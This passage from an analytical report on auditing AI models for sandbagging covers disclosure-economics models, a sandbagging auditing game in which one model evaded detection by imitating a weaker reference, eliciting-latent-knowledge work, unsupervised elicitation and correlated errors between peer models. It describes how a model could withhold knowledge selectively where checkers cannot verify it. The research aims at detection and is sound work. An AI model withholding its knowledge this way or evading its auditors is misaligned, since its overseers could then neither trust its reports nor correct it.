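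*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. It explicitly stated the conditions under which he discloses everything, which are that communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding. The 140 phenomena in the invented audit come close to meeting these conditions. The baseline has shown that there is something to explain, so the auditor can treat a blank answer from the subject much as Grossman's buyers treat an unlabelled box.

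Unravelling stops if the seller might have no information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold news that would move their firm's share price without affecting its future earnings. In the version of his model that Smith presents, investors can't be sure that a manager has any news, and a manager who has none can't prove it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that, in ordinary sales, sellers with bad enough news can therefore pass for sellers with none.

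Let *u* be the probability that the manager has no information. Informed managers stay silent if their news is worth less than some value *T*, and F(T) is the probability that news falls below that value. Smith derives the probability that a silent manager is simply uninformed:

P(uninformed, given silence) = u / (u + (1 − u)F(T))

*T* is the value at which a manager gains nothing from speaking, because investors already assume that value when they hear nothing. Smith proves that *T* rises with *u*, so an informed manager can conceal more when ignorance is more plausible.

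Grossman's apple example shows the size of the effect. Suppose every number of apples from zero to 100 is equally likely, and there is a 25% chance that the seller never counted them. In Dye's model, informed sellers then stay silent whenever they have fewer than about 33 apples. Half of the unlabelled boxes are uncounted and hold 50 apples on average. The other half come from sellers hiding a low count and hold about 17 on average, so buyers value an unlabelled box at about 33 apples. Even if the chance of an uncounted box is only 1%, informed sellers with fewer than about 9 apples benefit from silence.

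In an audit, *u* is 1 − *k*, the probability that the subject doesn't know the explanation. This probability is close to zero for the 140 phenomena and may be very high for the other 60. Those 60 probably also include the most advanced things the subject knows, so silence is least informative where an auditor would most like to draw conclusions from it.

The analogy is limited because a seller wants the box to seem full, whereas a subject that sandbags tries to seem less knowledgeable than it is. Unravelling would put pressure on such a subject only if silence had a drawback for it, for instance if the developer refused to release it until it gave an explanation. That policy is reasonable for the 140 phenomena, but for the other 45 it would punish an honest subject for its ignorance and encourage it to make explanations up. Grossman also assumes that sellers can't lie, whereas a subject can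 falsely say "I don't know". A buyer can count the apples afterwards, but an auditor has no similar way to check what the subject knew.

### An auditing game with a trusted weaker model

The auditing game that Taylor and colleagues reported in December 2025 shows how badly auditors can do when they use a weaker model as their standard. The blue team could compare each of the five models with the trusted Llama reference, but not with one another. To win, the team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to all three honest ones.

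They spent 160 person-hours on the first phase and judged one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and judged two correctly. Guessing by coin toss would have got 2.5 right on average.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Blue team's probability, first phase | Blue team's probability, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
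| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team probably exaggerated these probabilities because the rules rewarded confident answers, but their mistakes are still informative. Because Cedar imitated the reference, it showed no suspicious shortfall, and neither reading its transcripts nor varying its prompts revealed the imitation.

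The case of Baobab, an honest model, is closer to the coverage gap. Baobab answered 49.9% of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 30% for the reference model, so a check only for scores below the reference would not have flagged it. An AI agent that analysed the transcripts still accused it of sandbagging, partly on the grounds that a score so close to 50% looked calibrated to avoid suspicion. The blue team had no standard for how far above the reference Baobab should have scored, and the agent guessed wrong.

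The blue team accused Yew, the padded copy of the reference, because they expected every model in the game to be more capable than the reference. In terms of Bayes' rule, they had set *k* too high. Taylor and colleagues highlight this role of prior expectations.

The blue team also used the reference model to judge whether a model's reaction to a prompt was normal. They gave each model a range of prompts, including Bible verses, in case one unlocked hidden ability, and looked for improvements much larger than the reference model's. But different honest models improved with different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to how another honest model would react. Oak repeatedly made errors with its tools on the hacking tasks where it was sandbagging, but the reference model made some similar errors, so the team couldn't rule out honest incompetence.

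The blue team later trained Cedar on a correct demonstration from a stronger model in the Claude family. When only the frontier model has the relevant knowledge, no stronger model can provide such a demonstration. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a short account of the game, also warns that this training may be infeasible on open-ended tasks, where nobody can easily demonstrate a perfect answer.

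The game involved only one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier practice round, so it doesn't establish a failure rate for auditors in general. In a commentary on the results, Taylor and Bloom add that a model that sandbags of its own accord would probably have to reason about it and might give itself away, but it might also actively resist attempts to draw out its abilities.

### Problems that only one model could solve

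The areas where only a frontier model has knowledge are hard to identify, because someone has to know that the weaker models fail there. Mathematics is an unusually clear case. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presented 68 open questions connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. Nobody had published a solution to any of them as of August 2026.

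Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A proof or disproof counted as a solution only if it passed an automatic check in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

One of Astra's solutions was about how many colours are needed to colour a graph, a network of points joined by lines, so that joined points have different colours. Erdős suspected that a graph could come very close to needing only two colours and yet need infinitely many. Astra showed that a graph that comes close enough never needs more than three.

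Nothing suggests that Astra held back in this test. But suppose it had found both solutions and reported failure, and an auditor had used Fable 5.1 as the baseline. The results would have been five scores of zero, with no shortfall to investigate. The auditor would have needed an independent reason to think Astra could solve one of these problems, and the other models' scores in August provided none.

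A model can also fail at a problem it is able to solve, even when it is trying. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, in which Astra solved three more of the problems. It solved two of these in only one of three attempts each. A single failure on either would have been weak evidence that Astra couldn't solve it, even if the auditor were certain that it was trying. But 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems produced no solutions, which makes inability a more plausible explanation there.

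The boundary also moves quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Once the solutions enter later models' training data, a weak baseline may be able to explain them, which would take them out of the coverage gap. Meanwhile, newer frontier models will understand things that this baseline does not. Each time either model changes, an auditor therefore has to reassess which phenomena are covered.

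### Can the auditor close the gap with the baseline alone?

An auditor might have the baseline check the subject's explanations instead of producing its own, since checking is often easier. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that two numbers are the factors of a third, even if they could never have found those factors themselves. Similarly, the Lean checker confirmed Astra's proofs, although none of the other models had found a proof.

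Checking works only on what the subject submits. In the official run, 66 of Astra's attempts didn't count as solutions, and a proof checker can't distinguish an attempt that failed from one that the model failed on purpose. It also can't show that a correct explanation is complete. "Salt attacks the alloy" may be true and still leave out most of what the subject knows about why the alloy cracks. In Grossman's terms, checking helps prevent the seller from lying about the apples, but it doesn't show buyers whether the seller has counted them.

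Checking can be difficult too. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, most open problems in mathematics call for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a computer can quickly test. Writing the proof in Lean makes the check reliable but can take enormous effort. An OpenAI model's solution to another of Erdős's problems took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a deep result that the Lean library lacked. The First Proof project relies on human judgement instead, and had 30 experts referee 39 submissions. Explanations in chemistry or of a model's own behaviour have no equivalent of Lean.

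A more promising suggestion is to use the baseline's partial knowledge. A model that can't fully explain why the alloy cracks may still identify salt as a factor. If the subject claims to know nothing about the cracking, the auditor can flag that answer, as long as the scoring gives enough credit for the baseline's partial explanation. In the invented audit, the baseline might have had partial knowledge of 10 of the 45 phenomena. The subject's complete silence on those 10 would then be suspicious, leaving only 35 that the check couldn't cover.

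But the subject can avoid detection by giving the partial explanation itself. If it mentions only salt, it has matched the baseline and may still be withholding the whole mechanism. The formula for the unnoticed amount also shows this. Suppose again that the subject could score 60% and the threshold is 12 points. If the baseline's score rises from 0 to 20%, the subject can no longer say nothing without being noticed, but it can still give an explanation worth 8% and withhold the other 52 points. Comparison with a partly informed baseline is therefore good for detecting total silence but poor for detecting selective answers.

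The auditor can also give the baseline more time and better tools, since some knowledge that looks exclusive to a frontier model turns out to be within a weaker one's reach. In August 2026, after OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems, thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quoted Ryan Fedasiuk's observation that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable had since proved one of the results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Another commentator thought that the main obstacle was often asking the right question. These reports are informal, but they suggest that an auditor shouldn't conclude that a phenomenon is beyond the baseline's knowledge after one quick failure.

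But in those cases, people knew which question to ask because Astra had already answered it. If the subject withholds its answer, the auditor gets no such hint and has to spread the extra effort over every phenomenon the baseline failed to explain. This can be expensive. Epoch AI's official run with Astra cost about $20,000 and solved two problems, while all its attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five. Tools don't always help. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models a library of 476,000 mathematics papers and let them delegate work to other agents, although neither had improved accuracy in an earlier test on a different set of open conjectures.

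Extra resources also complicate the comparison. If the baseline gets a week and the subject gets an hour, the subject's shortfall may only reflect the difference in time. If both get a week, the subject will probably learn to explain more too, and part of the gap will reappear. Where the subject has privileged access to the reasons for its own behaviour, extra time won't give the baseline that access.

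## Whether openness on checked phenomena carries over to unchecked ones

If an auditor finds no withholding on the phenomena that the baseline can explain, the subject may be just as open about everything else. But a subject that explains only what someone could catch it omitting would produce the same result, so the auditor needs another reason to believe it is open about the rest. Since 2021, researchers have studied a closely related problem called *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which is how to train a model to report what it knows about things its trainers can't see.

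### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The system can only predict the resulting video correctly if it takes the swap or tampering into account, so in some sense it has information about what happened.

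The trainers could add a *reporter*, a component that uses the system's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can reward correct answers only in cases they understand, so they train it on scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two different reporters would do equally well on these scenes. A *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. If a clever plan later fools the people watching, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

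Both reporters get the same score in training, so the data doesn't determine which one the trainers end up with. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, because the system already has to understand the scene and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. But they found no guarantee that it would. If the trainers mislabel some scenes, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes.

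In an audit, the baseline corresponds to the people watching the video. The equivalent of a human simulator would be a subject that explains why an alloy cracks only as far as the baseline could, and claims not to know the rest. It might have picked up this habit from training that rewarded whatever its checkers accepted, without intending to conceal anything. The auditor would miss the same explanations if the concealment were deliberate.

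A better checker can check more phenomena, but some will remain beyond it. In one of the proposals that Christiano and colleagues consider, a person runs the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the scene truthfully. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits one that an observer hasn't considered. The observer sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that answers as the observer would gets the answer wrong and loses score. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses would pass, and would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. The same problem arises when AI assistants extend what the checkers understand. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. An auditor who only wants to know how likely a subject is to be open can be less strict.

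### The impossibility result

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restated the problem mathematically with *causal influence diagrams*, which are networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The variables represent chance events, an agent's decisions, or *utility*, the score that training rewards. An arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it decides. In their main example, a model reads a weather report with three measurements, such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody records it. The developers therefore can't score an answer about sunshine against the truth, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

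A variable is *latent* for someone who can't observe it directly. In ELK, the variable is latent for the person asking the question. The model may observe it directly or just be better at inferring it. For example, a drone may be able to work out the shape of a building from laser readings that its operators also receive but can't interpret.

An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. For a question about a variable Y, the answer y is honest if

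P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every other possible value y′

where P is the probability according to the agent's own picture of the world. An answer is *truthful* if Y really has the value y. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their rare mistakes, is honest but not truthful. The definition covers only answers that name a value, so it doesn't apply directly to "I don't know" or to an explanation that leaves out half the mechanism.

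The proof concerns an evaluator who scores answers by their own best guess. Suppose these guesses are right under every condition that occurs in training but wrong under at least one condition outside it. Two goals then lead to the same behaviour throughout training:

- give the most probable value of Y
- give the value that the evaluator will judge correct.

The two goals lead to different answers only where the evaluator is mistaken. If the training method does not favor one agent over another when both perform equally well in training, it may produce an *evaluation simulator*, which pursues the second goal, instead of an honest agent. A similar argument applies to withholding, because "explain everything you know" and "explain everything whose omission the checker could notice" lead to the same answers on every covered phenomenon.

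The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such training can't guarantee honesty, but not how likely the training is to fail. It also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. Developers who can't rule out a simulator obviously can't be certain that they have an honest agent. The proof adds that even perfect feedback during training doesn't rule out a simulator. It also makes the assumptions explicit, which makes it easier to look for a way around them.

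| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| The evaluator is wrong somewhere outside training | Matching the evaluator and telling the truth would be the same thing everywhere, so a simulator would do no harm. |
| The evaluator is never wrong in training | If the agent can predict the mistakes, every fully capable agent becomes a simulator. If the mistakes are random, honesty may still pay best. |
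| Training leaves out the conditions where the evaluator is wrong | If developers could learn the true answers there by other means, they could reward honesty and a simulator would lose score. |
| The agent performs perfectly in training | A less capable agent might misjudge what the evaluator believes, and its mistakes could show up on checked questions. |
| The method is indifferent between agents that perform equally well | A method that favoured honest agents, for instance by examining their internal activity, could succeed. |
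| The developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables | Honesty becomes harder to define, because a question may refer to something that has no counterpart in the agent's picture of the world. |

Some evidence suggests that examining a model's internals can help. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024) describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the middle layers could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. But researchers trained the most successful classifiers on questions whose answers they already knew. On questions that nobody can check, an auditor would have to trust that such a classifier had learned to detect what is true rather than what people believe.

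### Experiments on questions without a checker

*Unsupervised elicitation* tries to avoid the need for a checker altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a set of statements as true or false and searched for the labels that fitted together best. They scored each set of labels as follows:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

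Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can infer each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. The second term penalises labels that can't all be correct, such as "true" for two different answers to the same sum. The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had produced.

On tests of mathematical correctness and common misconceptions, this method worked as well as training on the correct answers. The result most relevant to an auditor comes from a task that models do much better than people: deciding which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, is more likely to be the man's. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. With this method the model was right 80% of the time, the same as with correct labels and well above its accuracy with human labels. So the method can draw out a model's knowledge even where its human checkers are weak, as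 long as the model has no reason to hide it. The method did no better than chance at picking the better of two poems when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, because the model had no way to infer that criterion.

However, coherence alone doesn't identify the truth, because labels that record what people believe may fit together just as well. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, examined this weakness and two others. They also tested *easy-to-hard generalisation*, in which researchers train on easy questions with known answers and hope the result carries over to hard ones. An auditor makes a similar assumption when extending a clean result to unchecked phenomena. In their test, the easy questions were about which of two numbers was larger.

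In one test, Llama-3.1-8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. The prompt also gave a professor's answer, randomly chosen to match one of the two solutions. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. In another test, the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were true. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. The effect of the professor's opinion is especially relevant here, because a method that picks up what an authority believes would select a human simulator.

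The second weakness appears when nearly all the training examples are of one kind. The researchers used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, every method but one scored 0.75 or less. The exception was easy-to-hard generalisation, which wasn't affected because it ignores those sequences. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. An auditor whose checks have found only openness is in a similar position, with no examples of withholding to learn from.

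The last challenge was to recognise questions that have no answer. The researchers mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about how things ought to be. A good method would give confident scores to the solutions and middling ones to the claims. They measured the share of the variation in all scores that came from differences among the mathematics scores. This share would be 50% if the method treated both groups alike, and close to 100% if only the mathematics scores varied much. It stayed below 60% for every method that lacked correct labels for these tasks, including some that distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones well. Such methods would be little help in deciding whether a subject that outputs "I don't know" really has no answer.

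Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many predictors, and adding some easy labelled examples to the unsupervised methods. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. They warn that a failure may go unnoticed in real use, because the methods are meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Some of their datasets were artificial, and unlike Wen and colleagues, they did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model. They also excluded models that deliberately interfere with the test. The results are therefore better evidence that carry-over can fail in a cooperative model than of how often it would fail in a scheming one.

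### Training with an imperfect checker

A clean audit is hard to interpret because a model tends to suit its answers to its checker. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to use this tendency in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt, so the model learns how answers depend on who is judging. In deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training.

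In their first experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted texts, each labelled with its slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked for texts labelled "unbiased", a label that had never appeared in training. An automatic grader rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels made up a little under half of the drop. Related Claude models wrote the training texts and graded the results, which may have favoured the method.

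The second experiment is closer to an audit, because it rewarded a model for agreeing with a mistaken person. Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether someone's answer to a simple addition was right. If the answer was wrong, saying so earned 1 point, while approving it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. A model that couldn't see how suggestible the evaluator was gained nothing on average from pointing out the error. A model given correct labels for suggestibility could learn when honesty earned more. The researchers then tested the labeled model with a label of 0%, well below the lowest training label of 33%. It approved 21.6% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for the model without labels, but results varied widely between training runs. Six of the nine runs learned to follow the label, and the other three kept approving too many wrong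 answers.

A developer could adapt this idea by labelling each training explanation with what its checker could verify, then asking for explanations under a label that describes a checker who knows everything. Harris and colleagues warn that a model may treat a label as a clue to how its real evaluators work and ignore one that describes an evaluator who doesn't exist. They expect models to take the description at face value to some extent, but are unsure. This risk is particularly high for frontier-only knowledge, because the subject may have good reason to think that nobody can check it.

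The alternative is to use the weak supervisor as it is and hope the stronger model outperforms it. Harris and colleagues describe 2023 experiments by Burns and others in which strong models trained on a weak model's labels, without access to the correct answers, avoided some of the weak model's mistakes but copied others. The strong models avoided more of the mistakes when they had first been given extra training on material related to the task, perhaps because this made the right concept easier to find.

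Whether this would work against sandbagging depends on what the supervisor rewards. If it rewards agreement with its own explanations, a subject can earn full reward by copying them, much as Cedar copied the small model in the auditing game, and training would reinforce the withholding. If the supervisor can recognise a better explanation than it could have written, a subject that holds back loses reward on every phenomenon where the supervisor can see the difference. The subject might then become open in general, but it might equally learn to be open only with supervisors who can tell the difference.

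### How far to trust a clean result

Openness may carry over to unchecked phenomena because the same disposition may shape how the model explains both kinds. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler rules first, and "explain what you know" is simpler than "explain what you know if someone could notice you leaving it out". The second rule also requires the model to represent what the checker knows, but a frontier model probably does that already. "Say what the checker will accept" is also a simple rule, and ordinary training may reward it directly, so simplicity favours carry-over only weakly.

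A clean audit doesn't help the auditor tell a fully open subject from a selective one, which withholds only where it believes nobody can check. Suppose that before the audit, the auditor thinks there is a 60% chance that the subject is open about everything, a 30% chance that it withholds a tenth of its explanations regardless of topic, and a 10% chance that it is selective. The 140 clean results from the invented audit practically rule out the second possibility, because the chance that such a subject would show no shortfall is 0.9^140, or less than one in a million. The probability that the subject is fully open rises to 86%, and the probability that it is selective rises to 14%. Full openness is still six times as likely as selective withholding.

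This changes if the selective subject sometimes misjudges what the baseline knows. Suppose it has a 1% chance of mistaking each covered phenomenon for an uncovered one and withholding. The chance of 140 clean results is then 0.99^140, or 24%, and the probability that the subject is selective falls to about 4%. If the chance of a mistake is 5%, the probability that the subject is selective falls to about 0.01%. A clean result is therefore good evidence of general openness if the subject has trouble telling where the auditor can check.

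An auditor can make it harder for the subject to tell which phenomena can be checked by keeping the choice of baseline secret and varying it between audits. But the subject would probably still recognize that the baseline can answer a school chemistry question, so an open answer to that question is no evidence about how it treats unchecked phenomena. If only 20 of the 140 phenomena looked hard enough to cause confusion, and a selective subject would misjudge 5% of those, the clean result would leave a probability of about 6% that the subject is open only when it expects to be checked. The clean result carries over best to unchecked phenomena that resemble the hardest checked ones, and worst to problems that nobody is known to have solved.

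An auditor can get more direct evidence by changing what the subject believes about the checker while keeping the question the same. If the subject explains the alloy more fully after the auditor tells it that the checker can test the details in a laboratory, it was probably holding something back. The stock-trading experiment used the same principle when it varied what the manager already knew. The auditor has to keep the intended reader the same, because an honest teacher also explains more to an expert than to a beginner. If the explanation doesn't change, that is evidence that the subject's openness carries over to unchecked phenomena, unless the subject doubts what it was told about the checker.

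The auditor can also compare the subject's explanations of phenomena just inside and just outside the baseline's knowledge. An open subject's explanations should get worse gradually as the phenomena get harder. An abrupt drop where the baseline's knowledge ends would suggest that the subject is adjusting to the checker. If there are outcomes to predict, the auditor can measure the quality of the explanations with NSG, without a baseline explanation. To test whether the drop is a coincidence, the auditor can tell the subject about a second baseline with different strengths and see whether the drop moves.

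Checked and unchecked phenomena are hard to match for difficulty when nobody can explain the unchecked ones. The comparison is cleaner if the auditor already knows the explanations for some seemingly unchecked phenomena and the subject has no sign that the auditor knows them. A subject that is open only when it expects to be checked would then withhold what it knows about these phenomena, wrongly assuming they were unchecked, while a consistently open subject would answer as fully as it could.

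## Adding an independently trained peer

In the invented audit, the baseline couldn't explain 60 phenomena, and the subject claimed not to know the explanation for 45 of them. A comparison model that knows more than the baseline may be able to explain some of those 45. Suppose the auditor gives all 60 to a peer model, which is about as capable as the subject but comes from another developer. The peer explains 25 of them. The subject also explained 13 of these and claimed not to know the other 12.

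It is now suspicious that the subject did not explain those 12 phenomena, because a model much like it could. This doesn't prove that the subject is withholding explanations, since two equally capable models may have learned different things. The other 33 phenomena remain in the coverage gap.

In the earlier example, the auditor was 25% sure that the subject knew an explanation and thought it withheld 10% of what it knew. By Bayes' rule, if the subject didn't give the explanation, there was a 3% chance that it was withholding it. If the peer's success raises the 25% to 70%, that chance rises to 19%. The 70% is an assumption, but an auditor could estimate the figure from pairs of older models that nobody suspects of withholding. The auditor would take the things that one model explained and a weaker baseline didn't, and count how often the other model could explain them too.

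The 12 cases together are stronger evidence than any one of them. The peer explained 12 phenomena that the subject didn't, while the subject explained only two that the peer didn't. If the two models were equally knowledgeable and equally open, a split at least this lopsided in the peer's favour would happen less than 1% of the time. But a peer that simply knew more about the fields in the audit could produce the same split.

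The auditor also has to check whether the peer's explanations are good, because they may be plausible but unfounded. Scoring them by prediction can show this without an answer key.

### What makes a model a useful peer

The peer's knowledge should be comparable to the subject's. A peer with much less knowledge is just another baseline, and the success of a peer with much more is weak evidence of whether the subject could have explained the same thing. Overall benchmark scores are only a rough guide, so the auditor should compare the two models field by field, using questions that neither has a reason to fail.

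It also needs *separate training*. A peer trained on the subject's answers could not have learned from them any explanation that the subject left out, so the two models would tend to omit the same explanations. A model from the same developer may also have gone through the training that taught the subject to withhold them.

Finally, the peer must not share the frontier model's reasons for withholding information. Separate training doesn't guarantee this, because two developers may train their models to decline the same dangerous questions. Two models may also learn independently that claiming ignorance is safer than explaining something alarming.

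Comparable knowledge and separate training pull in opposite directions. Let *a* be the probability that the peer knows an explanation that the subject is withholding, and *q* the probability that the peer, if it knows the explanation, withholds it too. The chance that the peer exposes the withholding is then

a(1 − q)

A near-copy of the subject might know 95% of what the subject withholds but withhold 90% of that itself, so it would expose only 9.5% of cases. A more distant model that knows 60% and withholds 10% of that would expose 54%. An auditor should therefore accept a peer that knows somewhat less if it is more independent of the subject.

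### Censored models as a natural test

Several Chinese developers release models that avoid politically sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used these models to study dishonesty that no experimenter had introduced. They also show how an outside model can reveal what another model leaves out.

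They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and collected five answers to each from Qwen3-32B. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To establish the true facts, they collected 20 answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model of similar ability. They split these answers into single claims and kept those that appeared at least three times and that a third model confirmed. This gave them more than 1,500 facts, and they could then count how many a censored model mentioned, omitted or contradicted.

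An auditor could use the same procedure with a peer's explanations, but the peer's list alone wouldn't show that the subject knew the missing facts. Casademunt and colleagues had further evidence of knowledge because the Qwen models occasionally answered the same questions correctly. They also found ways to make truthful answers more common. They removed the chat formatting so that the model simply continued a text, showed it examples of truthful answers, or trained it to be honest about unrelated topics. None of these methods eliminated false answers, but an auditor could try them on the 12 suspicious phenomena. If the subject explains one of these phenomena after training on unrelated honesty examples, it must have had the knowledge already.

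The choice of outside model was crucial because DeepSeek and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers, also train their models to censor such topics. An auditor who had used a DeepSeek model as Qwen's peer would often have seen both models deflect for the same reason, and might have concluded that there was little to explain.

This is an easier case than a frontier audit. The events are well documented, the researchers knew which topics to look at, and they chose questions specifically because they produced some true answers along with the false ones. An auditor checking knowledge that only the frontier model has would have none of these advantages.

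### How independent today's models are

No study seems to have measured how often separately developed frontier models withhold the same explanations. Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, which is a related sign of dependence. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 80% of the questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore introduced a measure that allows for accuracy, called *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement*, or CAPA:

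CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each answers according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the same probability for independent models of the same accuracy that spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a higher score means their mistakes are more alike.

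Suppose two models always commit to a single answer and each gets 80% of a set of four-option questions right. Independent models would both be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If the two models actually agree on 75% of the questions, their CAPA is (75 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or about 0.28.

Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, which is a problem for an auditor, who needs capable peers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that using a different network architecture might not be enough to make models more diverse.

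*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but on the first leaderboard this added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. The paper's regression predicts that two models from different companies would agree on about 60% of their shared errors if both had average accuracy, and about 74% if each were one standard deviation more accurate.

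Three studies found similar dependence in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three frontier models from different providers as judges of other models' answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates.

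Statisticians express the cost of such dependence as an *effective number* of independent sources. If the errors of *n* models have an average correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their answers helps only as much as averaging this many independent models:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table applies this formula to three sources in each setting.

| Sources | Correlation of errors | Effective number out of three |
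|---|---|---|
| Large models forecasting events (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Small models making estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| Frontier models judging answers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Human forecasters, for comparison | 0.1–0.3 | 1.9–2.5 |

Adding more models barely helps. At a correlation of 0.59, 30 small models are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. Choosing models from different sources may not help much either. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider, and small models from one family were not distinguishably more correlated than other small models.

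Some of this agreement comes from the questions. If a question has one very tempting wrong answer, two models may both choose it even if their training had little in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by checking how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. An auditor who wants to know whether two models share a training history should make this correction. It matters less to an auditor deciding how much weight to give the models' agreement, because agreement on a wrong answer is misleading whatever its cause.

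Two models can confidently make the same mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions, and when they chose the same wrong answer, both tended to give it consistently. The sample was small and the excess agreement was not statistically significant, but an auditor still shouldn't treat two firm, matching explanations as confirmation.

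In the invented audit, this dependence affects the 33 remaining phenomena more than the 12 the peer explained. If the subject and the peer have similar gaps, or similar reasons to withhold, then hearing "I don't know" from both is little more evidence that an explanation is beyond current models than hearing it from one. On the 12, similarity makes the subject's silence more suspicious, because a model with similar knowledge would probably know the explanation too.

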